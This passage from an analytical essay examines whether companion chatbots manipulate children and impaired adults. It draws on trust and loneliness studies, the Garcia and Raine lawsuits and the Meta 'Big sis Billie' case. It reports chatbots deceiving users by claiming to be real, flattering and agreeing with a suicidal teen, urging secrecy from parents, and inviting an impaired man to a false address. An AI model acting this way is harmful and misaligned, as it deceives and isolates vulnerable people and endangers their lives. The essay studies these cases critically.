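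Later work suggests that young children's trust is fairly selective. In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a human and a robot naming objects. The children preferred to learn new words from whichever had been accurate. When both had been accurate, they leaned toward the robot.

Radesky and colleagues are more worried. They cite a study of six- to ten-year-olds in which 41% thought they could trust an AI assistant with a secret and 65% thought it could be a friend. Only 46% thought it could think, so some of the children must have been using "friend" loosely. Some middle school students believe that ChatGPT is always correct. Radesky and colleagues call this overtrust and warn that children who overtrust a technology, especially one they are attached to, are more likely to follow its advice.

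Trusting a confident speaker is often sensible for a child, although the word "overtrust" suggests an error of reasoning. A six-year-old can't check most of what she hears, and the people around her who sound sure usually know more than those who hesitate. Tenney and colleagues found in 2011 that five- and six-year-olds judged speakers both by how confident they sounded and by whether they had been right. Unlike adults, though, the children did not trust a speaker less when his confidence was a poor guide to his accuracy.

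A child who trusts people who sound confident is following a good rule, as long as confidence goes with knowledge. A language model can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one, and a child who believes the false answer has reasoned much as she should. An adult who knows how such systems work has less excuse for believing it.

A boy is usually right to trust someone who tells him "I've got your back", because most people who say that intend to help him. Kim and colleagues' relational chatbot used those words, and adolescents rated it as somewhat more trustworthy, although most of them had used chatbots before. If this trust is a weakness in Rudinow's sense, it is also a useful habit, which a machine can trigger without the commitment to help that normally comes with such words. Training children out of the habit would be a poor remedy, since they need it with people.

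### Three readings and a kind teacher

Suppose Leo, the thirteen-year-old who has changed schools, eats lunch alone. His maths teacher notices, greets him by name and asks about football. Leo starts doing his homework, partly to please her. She has gained influence over him through his loneliness, but few people would call her a manipulator. Anyone who condemns a friendly chatbot for exploiting loneliness should be able to explain why the teacher is different.

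Exploitation could be defined as targeting a weakness. That would cover an app that a company advertised to friendless teenagers, or one that became more affectionate whenever a user mentioned being alone. But it would also cover the teacher, who directs her kindness at Leo because he is lonely. Requiring personal gain as well would exclude the teacher and still cover a swindler who courts a lonely widower for his savings. It would also cover a private tutor who is kind to nervous pupils partly so that they keep booking lessons, and most parents would forgive him if the lessons were good. Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't show targeting, since every participant read the same two conversations.

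On another reading, influence exploits a weakness if it works better on people who have that weakness. This reading comes closest to the experiment's findings, but it is the least plausible account of manipulation. Kindness generally means more to lonely people, so this standard would count the teacher and everyone who answers a helpline as manipulators. An unequal effect isn't wrong in itself, though it is a reason to take care and perhaps to study vulnerable users separately.

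The remaining possibility is that an influence exploits a weakness when it relies on that weakness and makes it worse. Leo's teacher passes this test if she seats him beside another boy who likes football and he gradually needs her less. She would fail it, even if she was fond of him, if she had him spend every lunch hour in her classroom and told him that the other boys would never understand him. Hohl's condition that no parent should be the dominant influence on a child's values has a similar purpose. A chatbot fails the test if a boy who turns to it because he is lonely becomes lonelier and so turns to it more.

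Of these readings, only this one clears the kind teacher without an extra clause about her motives. It is not a complete definition of manipulation, because the swindler may take the widower's savings in an afternoon without making him any lonelier. As with pressure, it should cover only effects that the influencer could foresee, so an overprotective grandfather who unwittingly makes a timid child more timid has not manipulated her. The reading works best for lasting relationships, which companion chatbots offer.

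Radesky and colleagues propose a rule with much the same effect for products used by minors. A chatbot's rapport with a young user should always serve a specific goal, such as effective tutoring or therapy, and should never try to build attachment for its own sake. This would be too strict for the teacher, who may simply like Leo, but it is more reasonable for software. Software isn't harmed if a child doesn't become attached to it, although the company that sells it might be.

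### Whether friendly chatbots make lonely people lonelier

A friendly chatbot could plausibly deepen loneliness. Ha, a researcher quoted in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), says that people learn how to conduct relationships during their teenage years, through emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family. Neugnot-Cerioli adds that adolescents learn partly from embarrassment, disagreement and rejection, which show them that they have misjudged something. A chatbot that always agrees and never gets bored gives a boy like Leo little of this practice, so he may find other teenagers harder work than before.

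*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of the question, followed adults. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later. Those who were more engaged with the chatbots at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

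The deepening reading would predict this pattern, but the associations were small and don't establish a cause. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only at follow-up, so people who already had little company may have been the ones who kept using the chatbots. Heavy use at the start had no direct link with lower well-being later. Nearly two-thirds of participants also dropped out.

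*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports a milder result from a randomized experiment. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but the article does not report that it made anyone lonelier. Its main drawback may be that it takes time students could have spent with each other.

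Other experiments are more favourable to chatbots. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than journaling or watching YouTube. People felt better because they felt heard. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up across sessions. De Freitas also notes that the students who texted each other in the two-week experiment had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage over the chatbot.

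The best evidence that a warm chatbot can help lonely people comes from a trial with 977 distressed university students in Israel, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 on a 21-point scale among those who used Kai, but rose by more than a point in the other two groups. Very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely ones, and students with weaker relationships improved more because they used it more.

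A critic who considers a chatbot exploitative whenever it works better on lonely people would have to condemn Kai for this result. The result is compatible with the deepening reading, since the students who relied on Kai most were improving. But the trial measured outcomes such as anxiety and life satisfaction, not whether the students became less lonely. Unlike a typical companion app, Kai teaches techniques from established therapies, and clinicians review conversations that its software flags as possible emergencies. Its users were 18 to 32 years old, and a thirteen-year-old might use it quite differently.

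Some adolescents seem to use chatbots to help them connect with other people. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% said they used AI companions to practise social interactions and 12% for emotional or mental health support. More than half of the parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the relational style for their own child, especially when they imagined a young person who felt lonely or judged by peers.

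Friendship is also a small part of what most young people do with chatbots. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps on devices their parents monitored. On 62% of the days when a child used a given app, they used it as a tool, such as for schoolwork, and on 6% they had a friend-like conversation with it. The true share of friend-like conversation could be higher, because children who know their parents have installed monitoring software may confide less.

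Some products seem to offer warmth without encouraging isolation. Flourish, the wellness app that produced no manipulative replies in the farewell audit, was tested in a six-week randomized trial with 486 American undergraduates. Those who received the app reported less loneliness than those on a waiting list and also felt closer to the community around them.

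## Manipulation without intent, and the lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, brought the first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot and a teenager's death. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with the company's two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law, which represents her, describes her son's suicide as the predictable result of the defendants' conduct after "months of manipulation" by the app's characters. But if manipulation requires intent, it is unclear who manipulated the boy, because the software may have had no intentions and the company may have wanted only to keep its users.

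### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) says her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys. By early summer he was spending more time alone in his room and had left the school basketball team. He slept badly, was often late for school and spent his snack money on a $9.99 monthly subscription. A therapist who saw him five times that winter diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, but didn't know about the app and recommended less social media. In February 2024, after he got into trouble at school, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few loving messages with Daenerys and died by suicide shortly afterward.

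Much of the complaint concerns design. Garcia alleges that the company made its characters seem human to keep people on the app and collect more valuable data. An ellipsis appeared while a character was "typing", although the software doesn't pause to choose its words. Characters stuttered and wrote "uhm", and many insisted they were real people when users asked. Garcia argues that the founders knew how well such features work. Both were listed as co-authors on a Google paper acknowledging that people extend social expectations to human-like systems even when they know the systems aren't human.

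Garcia also alleges that the company knew it was dealing with children. The app's rating was 12 and over until the summer of 2024, and Sewell mentioned his age in his chats. She says the company designed the technology to exploit minors' "diminished decision-making capacity", a legal claim that is close to the vulnerability account of manipulation.

Some of the allegations concern messages in which the Daenerys character told Sewell that it loved him and wanted to be with him, and took part in sexual role play. When he mentioned suicidal thoughts, it kept returning to the subject, and once treated a doubt he raised as no reason to hold back. Other messages are more mixed. In one exchange, he promised to keep living and asked Daenerys not to hurt herself. The character promised, then asked him to stay loyal and not to encourage romantic interest from other women.

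### The 2025 ruling and the settlement

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before it heard any evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore shows which legal theories the judge thought plausible enough to continue, but it does not establish what the company did or why Sewell died.

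The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims, because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. The judge was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from design defects, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, rather than from ideas or expressions within the app. Claimed affection is hard to classify this way, because "I love you" is an expression, but building a character that will say it to any fourteen-year-old is a design choice.

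Garcia did not have to show that anyone meant to harm her son. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that she argued the defendants knew, or with reasonable care should have known, what their chatbot would do. The judge accepted that this could support a negligence claim. Under Florida law, people owe a duty of care when their activity creates a general and foreseeable risk that they can control.

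The judge also let Garcia pursue a claim for deceptive trade practices, based partly on characters that insisted they were real. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires intentional or reckless conduct, but it failed for other reasons. There was no offensive physical contact, and the conduct was directed at Sewell rather than at his mother, who wasn't present.

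Goldman cautions in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome. The case ended in a settlement before any jury had weighed the allegations. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the January 2026 agreement covered the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled with other families. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case.

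### Raine v. OpenAI and the eight states

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents allege that it became his closest confidant. When Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. The Raines also allege that it told Adam it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother about his pain.

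The Raines later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards to increase engagement. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also cite the models' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter and agree) and imitation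 of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Associated Press notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version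 is any safer. Families have also continued to sue. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed a suit over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

If the allegations are true, discouraging a teenager from talking to his parents is the clearest case of manipulation among them. It cuts him off from the people most likely to notice that something is wrong, and it fails Hohl's standard, which requires anyone who addresses a child to leave room for other people in the child's life. Most parents would be alarmed if an adult stranger told their son to keep his pain from them. Claims of affection are more ambiguous, since many users of a role-play app ask for them. Agreeing with a teenager's despair is harder still to classify because it doesn't seem to steer him, though he may become surer of his worst thoughts when he hears them repeated back as reasonable. A system that agrees in order to please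 also gives him no sign of whether he is right.

### Whether someone has to intend it

Many definitions of manipulation, including Gorin's and Renzo's, require the manipulator to act intentionally. This requirement has some appeal because it separates manipulation from accidental influence. A sad song may keep a boy in bed all day, but the singer hasn't manipulated him. If intent is necessary and the Daenerys character had none, it did not manipulate Sewell, however much it influenced him.

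The company's designers did have intentions, though. Garcia alleges that they chose human-like features to keep customers on the app longer than they would otherwise stay. If so, even a theorist who thinks manipulation requires intent could say that the company manipulated Sewell into staying, paying and confiding. Nobody alleges that the company wanted him to die, so on this view his death would be a foreseeable result of manipulation aimed at something else, or simply of negligence.

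Requiring intent could also let a company avoid a charge of manipulation by not checking what its model learns from users' responses. Suppose a company rewards a model for long conversations and never checks how it achieves them, and the model learns to plead, flatter and claim to be lonely. Most people would call it manipulation if a programmer had written the same messages to keep children online. It would be odd to excuse the company because training produced the messages and nobody at the company looked at them.

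One alternative is to drop the requirement of intent. Kate Manne argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of it, as when a neglected relative gives lavish presents that make her family feel guilty. Her example shows that a manipulator needn't have a conscious plan, but the relative still has motives, which a chatbot may not have.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, goes further by separating manipulating someone from being manipulated. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever caused the injustice. His example is Othello, who kills his wife because Iago tricks him into believing she is unfaithful. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello would still have been manipulated. If a bad dream had given Othello the same belief, his error would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him.

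On this account, Sewell was manipulated if his attachment to Daenerys resulted "in the right way" from a wrong done to him, such as a false claim to be a real person, whether or not the model intended anything. But the account needs an independent view of what people owe a fourteen-year-old. It also depends heavily on what "in the right way" means. If a landlord cheats a family of its rent money and the son steals bread, an injustice explains the theft, but the landlord hasn't manipulated the boy into stealing.

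Or machines may manipulate people only in a looser sense, an idea that philosophers including Jessica Pepp and Sven Nyholm have explored. A court or legislature could then treat a chatbot's conduct as similar enough to manipulation to regulate, without settling whether a model can have aims. That would be enough for many practical purposes, such as banning chatbots from telling children to hide things from their parents. But the looser sense is little help in assigning blame. If Daenerys "manipulated" Sewell only as a slot machine "tempts" a gambler, the question becomes whether the people who built and sold the chatbot are responsible.

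### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's account is more useful here. He describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone because it works, not because it helps that person see what reasons there are. Klenk compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and a manipulator may likewise not care whether the other person has good reasons to do what the manipulator wants.

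This account closely fits Garcia's allegations about design. Neither an ellipsis that imitates typing nor a stutter gives a user a reason to stay. If the company chose these features because they held people's attention, it was careless in Klenk's sense, even if everyone there wished Sewell well. The account can also cover replies that nobody wrote, if the company chose a system that would produce whatever kept the conversation going.

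Marcia Baron takes a similar position but keeps a role for intent. In her view, a manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how she brings it about, though she need not think of herself as manipulating anyone. Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway, so Baron's standard is harder to meet than Klenk's. Garcia's complaint describes the defendants' conduct as reckless "at best" and as knowing exploitation at worst. To show recklessness, she would have needed evidence of what the designers knew, such as internal warnings about children who became attached. Under Klenk's standard, she would have needed to show only how the designers made their choices.

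Klenk's account may be too broad, particularly for children. A father sings a lullaby because it works, and a parent offers a toddler a choice of two jumpers because it prevents a tantrum. Neither is trying to reveal reasons, and nor is a novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger to keep people reading. Klenk can reply that carelessness matters only where someone owes the other person attention to their reasons, but then he has to explain when people owe each other that attention. Role play is a particularly awkward case because a boy who asks an app for a scene with a queen isn't asking for her reasons. When he tells the queen that he wants to die, however, he does need someone to attend to his reasons, and the story no longer excuses a failure to do so.

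### What a company owes a young user

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, ask when a company is morally responsible for what its chatbot does to people, without first deciding whether the chatbot manipulates them. They use a minimal standard, under which people are responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person in their position could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent.

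They treat chatbots as a kind of fiction. Most users know that a chatbot isn't a person but play along, much as a reader cries over a fictional character. Their paper's title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people linked to suicides after it appeared in 1774. Goethe couldn't see how a particular reader was reacting or rewrite copies people already owned, but a chatbot company can monitor conversations as they happen and change the product afterward. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, for example, the company altered them.

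Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company is more responsible than a novelist, even though users help write the story and nobody at the company chooses each line. The company can't predict what a chatbot will tell a particular boy, but it can foresee that some users will become attached and that some will talk about suicide. Its design also makes attachment more likely. Chatbots remember past conversations, appear in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, and produce lines such as "I missed you". These features weaken the boundary between the story and the user's life. Garcia alleges that her son wasn't mature enough to understand that Daenerys wasn't real. On Voinea and colleagues' view, her case doesn't depend entirely on that, because people can be deeply moved by a character they know to be invented.

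Voinea and colleagues name children and teenagers among the people most likely to confuse the fiction with reality. The same standard of reasonable care can apply to users of all ages, but it requires more when they are young, just as it requires drivers to slow down near a school. A company that lists its app for twelve-year-olds has to plan for them. Character.AI added a notice to its chats that "everything Characters say is made up", which might be enough for most adults. But a lonely boy who has talked to the same character every night for months may need the chatbot itself to break character.

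The Florida ruling is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't go as far. Garcia had argued that the company's control over an app aimed at minors created a special duty to Sewell, but the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that she cited no authority for this. The court relied instead on the general duty not to create foreseeable risks, which would apply to adults too.

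Monitoring is also less reliable than the argument suggests. Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that automated tools struggle with idioms and context. In their last exchange, Sewell told Daenerys that he would come home to her, and the character urged him to. Neither of them mentioned death, and in a love story the words would be harmless. But he had told the same character about suicidal thoughts before, so a system that checked the whole history might have detected the danger. Adolescents also have a claim to some privacy, including from a company, and reading everything they write would intrude on it. A sensible compromise might be to check conversations only for a few grave risks.

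Voinea and colleagues think a company that can't make a companion chatbot acceptably safe may have to limit who can use it or withdraw it. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on how much good the product does, and a role-play app for fourteen-year-olds has less benefit to weigh against a death than a medicine does.

### What court files can show about cause

Chat logs in court files can show what a model wrote to a boy, in what order, and whether he had given his age. Internal documents can show what a company knew and why it chose a feature, although the parties in the Garcia case settled before a trial could make such evidence public. Chat logs can also be incomplete. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and Garcia acknowledges that some of Sewell's chats are labeled "edited", so she can't tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful.

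No one can tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. Sewell's mood worsened after he started using the app, but mental health problems often begin in early adolescence, and an unhappy boy may turn to a chatbot because he is already getting worse. He was also in trouble at school and had just lost his phone. Several of these causes could have worked together. The app might have deepened a depression that it didn't start, or kept him from telling his therapist about it. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI points to suicidal thoughts that began before he used ChatGPT, but an earlier vulnerability doesn't rule out a later influence and may even explain why that influence was so strong.

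Lawsuits also can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Families sue after a death, while a teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline has no reason to go to court. A plaintiff's lawyers choose the worst messages from thousands, and the defendant's lawyers choose the referrals to help. To learn how often chatbots make suicidal teenagers worse, researchers would need conversations from a large, representative group of users and information about how they fared.

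Whether a chatbot manipulated a teenager is a separate question from whether it caused his death. If ChatGPT told Adam to hide his pain from his mother, that was wrong even if he would have hidden it anyway. Similarly, a stranger who urges a child to keep a secret does something wrong even if the child tells a parent right away.

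## Trickery, and a chatbot that told an impaired man it was real

Sewell Setzer's mother alleges that he never fully understood that Daenerys, a chatbot, wasn't real. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, was messaging a chatbot that presented itself as a woman. He had doubts and asked several times whether she was real, and the chatbot told him she was.

### What the chatbot told him

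In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed what happened from the chat transcript and interviews with the family. Bue, as his friends called him, had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically but could no longer concentrate well enough to cook, and Facebook became his main social outlet apart from his wife and children. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, tried to book a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

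The chatbot, "Big sis Billie", was a persona created by Meta that introduced itself as an older sister and confidante. Bue's first message was just the letter "T", apparently a typo. According to his daughter, Julie, every reply after that was flirtatious. Bue at first addressed Billie as a sister. In often garbled messages, he said he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked Billie. He never asked for romantic role play. When the chatbot claimed to have feelings "beyond just sisterly love", he suggested they wait and meet first, and it offered to visit him that weekend. He said he could visit Billie instead, then asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave him a New York address and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

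A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, but a blue check mark appeared beside the profile picture. Meta uses that mark to signal that a profile is authentic.

On 25 March Bue packed a suitcase. He wouldn't say who he was visiting, and Linda feared someone meant to rob him. She and Julie couldn't talk him out of going. Linda took him on an errand to the hardware store, got him chatting with the neighbours and hid his phone. His son called the police, who told Linda they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He fell near a car park while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

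Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said only that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the model whose likeness an earlier version had used, and didn't claim to be. The company's internal standards didn't restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet. After Horwitz's questions, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children, but it kept those that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Bue's death, its characters were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real and suggesting dates.

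### Levers and their proper settings

The Pulitzer Prizes citation, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, honours reporting on Meta's willingness to expose users to "scams and AI manipulation". The trickery account defines manipulation as inducing a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention, which explains why the word seems right for what happened to Bue.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives an influential version, which compares a manipulator to someone who moves another person's "psychological levers" away from their ideal settings. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones, her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions suit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may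 be about to lay people off. He says nothing false, but he wants to make her anxious so that she will be easier to bully into visiting his family.

Bue believed that a woman was waiting for him at an address in New York. His excitement would have suited a real invitation, and the talk of kisses probably distracted him from Linda's worries. But his desire to catch the train made sense given what he believed. He had even taken the obvious step of asking whether she was real. The stroke may have made him easier to convince, but the chatbot's answer would have been false no matter who asked.

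The account allows honest appeals to feeling. Someone who describes a famine vividly because she thinks sadness is the right response is moving her listener toward the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling", and it would cover the vegan mother who asks her son to imagine how the calf feels.

Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about who sets the ideal. Noggle thinks the influencer does, so a child who sulks because she truly thinks her wishes matter most isn't manipulating anyone, just as a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Claudia Mills similarly holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which the target's state of mind must actually be faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill adds that the fault must typically, or probably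 in the circumstances, be against the target's interests.

Bue's belief was objectively false and plainly against his interests. But Noggle's version also requires an intention to lead the target astray, and that is as hard to find here as in Sewell's case. It seems unlikely that anyone at Meta wanted an old man to believe the apartment was real.

### Klenk's objection

Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness doesn't require intent, and Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't require trickery either. For example, a husband tells his wife to eat the lunch he has cooked or he will hurt himself, and everything she believes about the situation may be true. A politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, so her voters believe something true for good reasons. A school cafeteria manager puts the healthy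 food where pupils are most likely to take it because he wants them to eat salad, and he doesn't care whether they choose it for a poor reason.

Klenk concludes that trickery theorists are wrong to focus on the target's mistake, which is usually a side effect if it occurs at all. He thinks the important fact is that the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the target. In later work, Noggle answers the husband example by counting giving in to pressure as another kind of mistake. The politician is harder for him to explain, though one could fairly call her a hypocrite rather than a manipulator.

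Carelessness describes Meta's internal standards well, since they included the statement that "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected an emphasis on engagement. But carelessness describes only the company's conduct, not what happened to Bue, who came to believe something false and acted on it. Both accounts seem necessary here, carelessness to explain what was wrong with how the chatbot influenced him and trickery to explain what the influence did.

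Klenk also suggests that parents often manipulate young children, and that this becomes less acceptable as the children get better at responding to reasons. By the same reasoning, manipulating an adult like Bue would become more acceptable as his mind declines. Klenk doesn't draw this conclusion, and anyone who wants to reject it needs to explain how losing autonomy differs from not having it yet.

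### Whether a disclaimer cures the deception

An "AI" label informs only users who know what the letters mean. This weakens any defense by a company in Meta's position that the letters were on the screen the whole time. Linda, a retired nurse, answered "It's a what?" when her daughter Julie opened the messages and told her that Billie was an AI.

Memory is another difficulty. *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* explains that decision-making capacity includes being able to retain the relevant information as well as weigh it, and a notice at the start of a chat only works if the user remembers it. But forgetful people can often understand something well for a while. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* describes a patient who lost the information after each appointment but was attentive enough to give informed consent on the spot. Such a person should be told that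 Billie is software when he asks, and again when the conversation turns to a visit. New York law requires a notice at the start and a reminder every three hours, but the reminder could easily miss both moments, since Bue's entire transcript is only about a thousand words long.

Even a user who remembered the label perfectly would have had to choose between believing it and believing the chatbot's answer. The notice said that some messages might be inaccurate, but not which ones. Someone who asks "Are you real?" already has a reason for doubt and wants the chatbot to settle it, so a general warning doesn't make up for a false answer.

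A label also does little about simulated affection. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robots that coach older people, lists three ways social robots can deceive users with cognitive disorders. Users may be wrong about who or what operates the device, take its programmed feelings for real ones, or mistake it for a living creature. The review mentions a concern that some older adults may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home. As with the Tamagotchi, someone could have this fear while knowing the robot is a machine.

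An honest answer might not have kept Bue at home, since he had already ignored his wife and daughter. Julie thinks it probably would have, because he would have had no reason to believe anyone was waiting for him.

### Earlier values and present wishes

An appeal to future autonomy can protect a child but does little for someone with advancing dementia, whose protection has to rest partly on his earlier values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal approach to patients who can't decide for themselves. If a patient was once competent, a surrogate tries to work out what he would have chosen. A young child has never been competent, so the surrogate asks what would be best for her. By analogy, one way to wrong a man with dementia is to turn him against what he has cared about all his life. Bue had put himself through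 an engineering degree by washing dishes, and used to walk Linda home from her hospital through a rough part of New York. His family could judge far better than any company whether he would have wanted, before his impairment, to run off to meet Billie.

Earlier values can't settle everything, though. A woman who prized her intellect may have insisted that nobody prolong her life if she developed dementia, but now that she has it, she enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes once she has lost the capacity for autonomy, which he defines as the ability to act from genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self.

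Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes this. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to put one's values into practice. A man in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about his family and about helping people, but his short-term memory is too poor for him to work out how to act on those values. Jaworska thinks that as long as he can value things, his present values have authority, and the people around him should help him act on them.

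If she is right, lying to such a man is worse than it may look, because he still has convictions but relies on other people for the facts he needs to act on them. Hospitality seems to have mattered to Bue, who used to throw neighbourhood barbecues. He had promised to show Billie "a wonderful time", and the chatbot gave him a false address for the visit.

Some philosophers doubt that people with dementia can still value things in the relevant sense. Jongsma and colleagues distinguish preferences, which grow out of values developed over time, from passing wishes, and think people with dementia probably have only wishes. *The problem of value change* calls this conclusion premature because it depends on a demanding definition of valuing. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* takes a middle position, in which earlier instructions should inform a decision but not dictate it,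 and any autonomy the person still has also counts.

The bioethicists Wasserman and Navin can largely avoid this dispute. In *Capacity for Preferences* (2018), they argue that what a patient wants matters for its own sake, even if he lacks decision-making capacity, and not only as evidence of what would be good for him or what he would once have chosen. They argue that liberty and respect for persons are enough to give his preferences weight. The commentary *In the Balance* (2018) describes these preferences as "relatively stable wishes or inclinations" toward one treatment over another. In *Capacity for Preferences and Pediatric Assent Implications for Pediatric Practice*, Navin and Wasserman (2019) base their view of children's treatment preferences on the same idea, not on autonomy. Another commentary, *You Can't Always Get (or Give) What You Want* (2018), agrees that preferences should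 inform a surrogate's decision but finds it unclear whether a separate "capacity for preferences" is a useful addition.

It is at least useful for thinking about manipulation, because it explains what a six-year-old and a man with dementia have in common without treating the man as a child. It also gives a reason to reject the idea that manipulation becomes more acceptable as reasoning declines, since a person who reasons badly still has wishes that other people can respect or engineer. Bue's wish is a hard case. He wanted very much to go to New York, but only because of a lie. Respecting him required telling him the truth about who was in New York, but it can hardly have required driving him to the station.

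### Agreement and objection in dementia research

Dementia researchers have had to turn respect for such wishes into a procedure. According to *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, an adult who can't consent may still be able to assent if she has at least a minimal grasp of some aspects of the study and can communicate a choice. A surrogate must also consent for her. American rules generally require researchers to seek assent from capable children, but no regulation requires it for these adults, which has caused some concern.

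Adults with impaired capacity, like children, need less understanding to object than to agree. *A Tale of Two Capacities* notes that researchers should respect dissent from either group, including physical signs of distress. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, if a person who lacks capacity indicates in any way that he wants to leave a study, researchers must withdraw him without delay, even if he understands little of what is going on. Clinical trials fall under separate rules, which give his refusal a different weight but require researchers to inform him as far as his capacity allows (*Research involving adults lacking capacity to consent* compares the two sets of rules).

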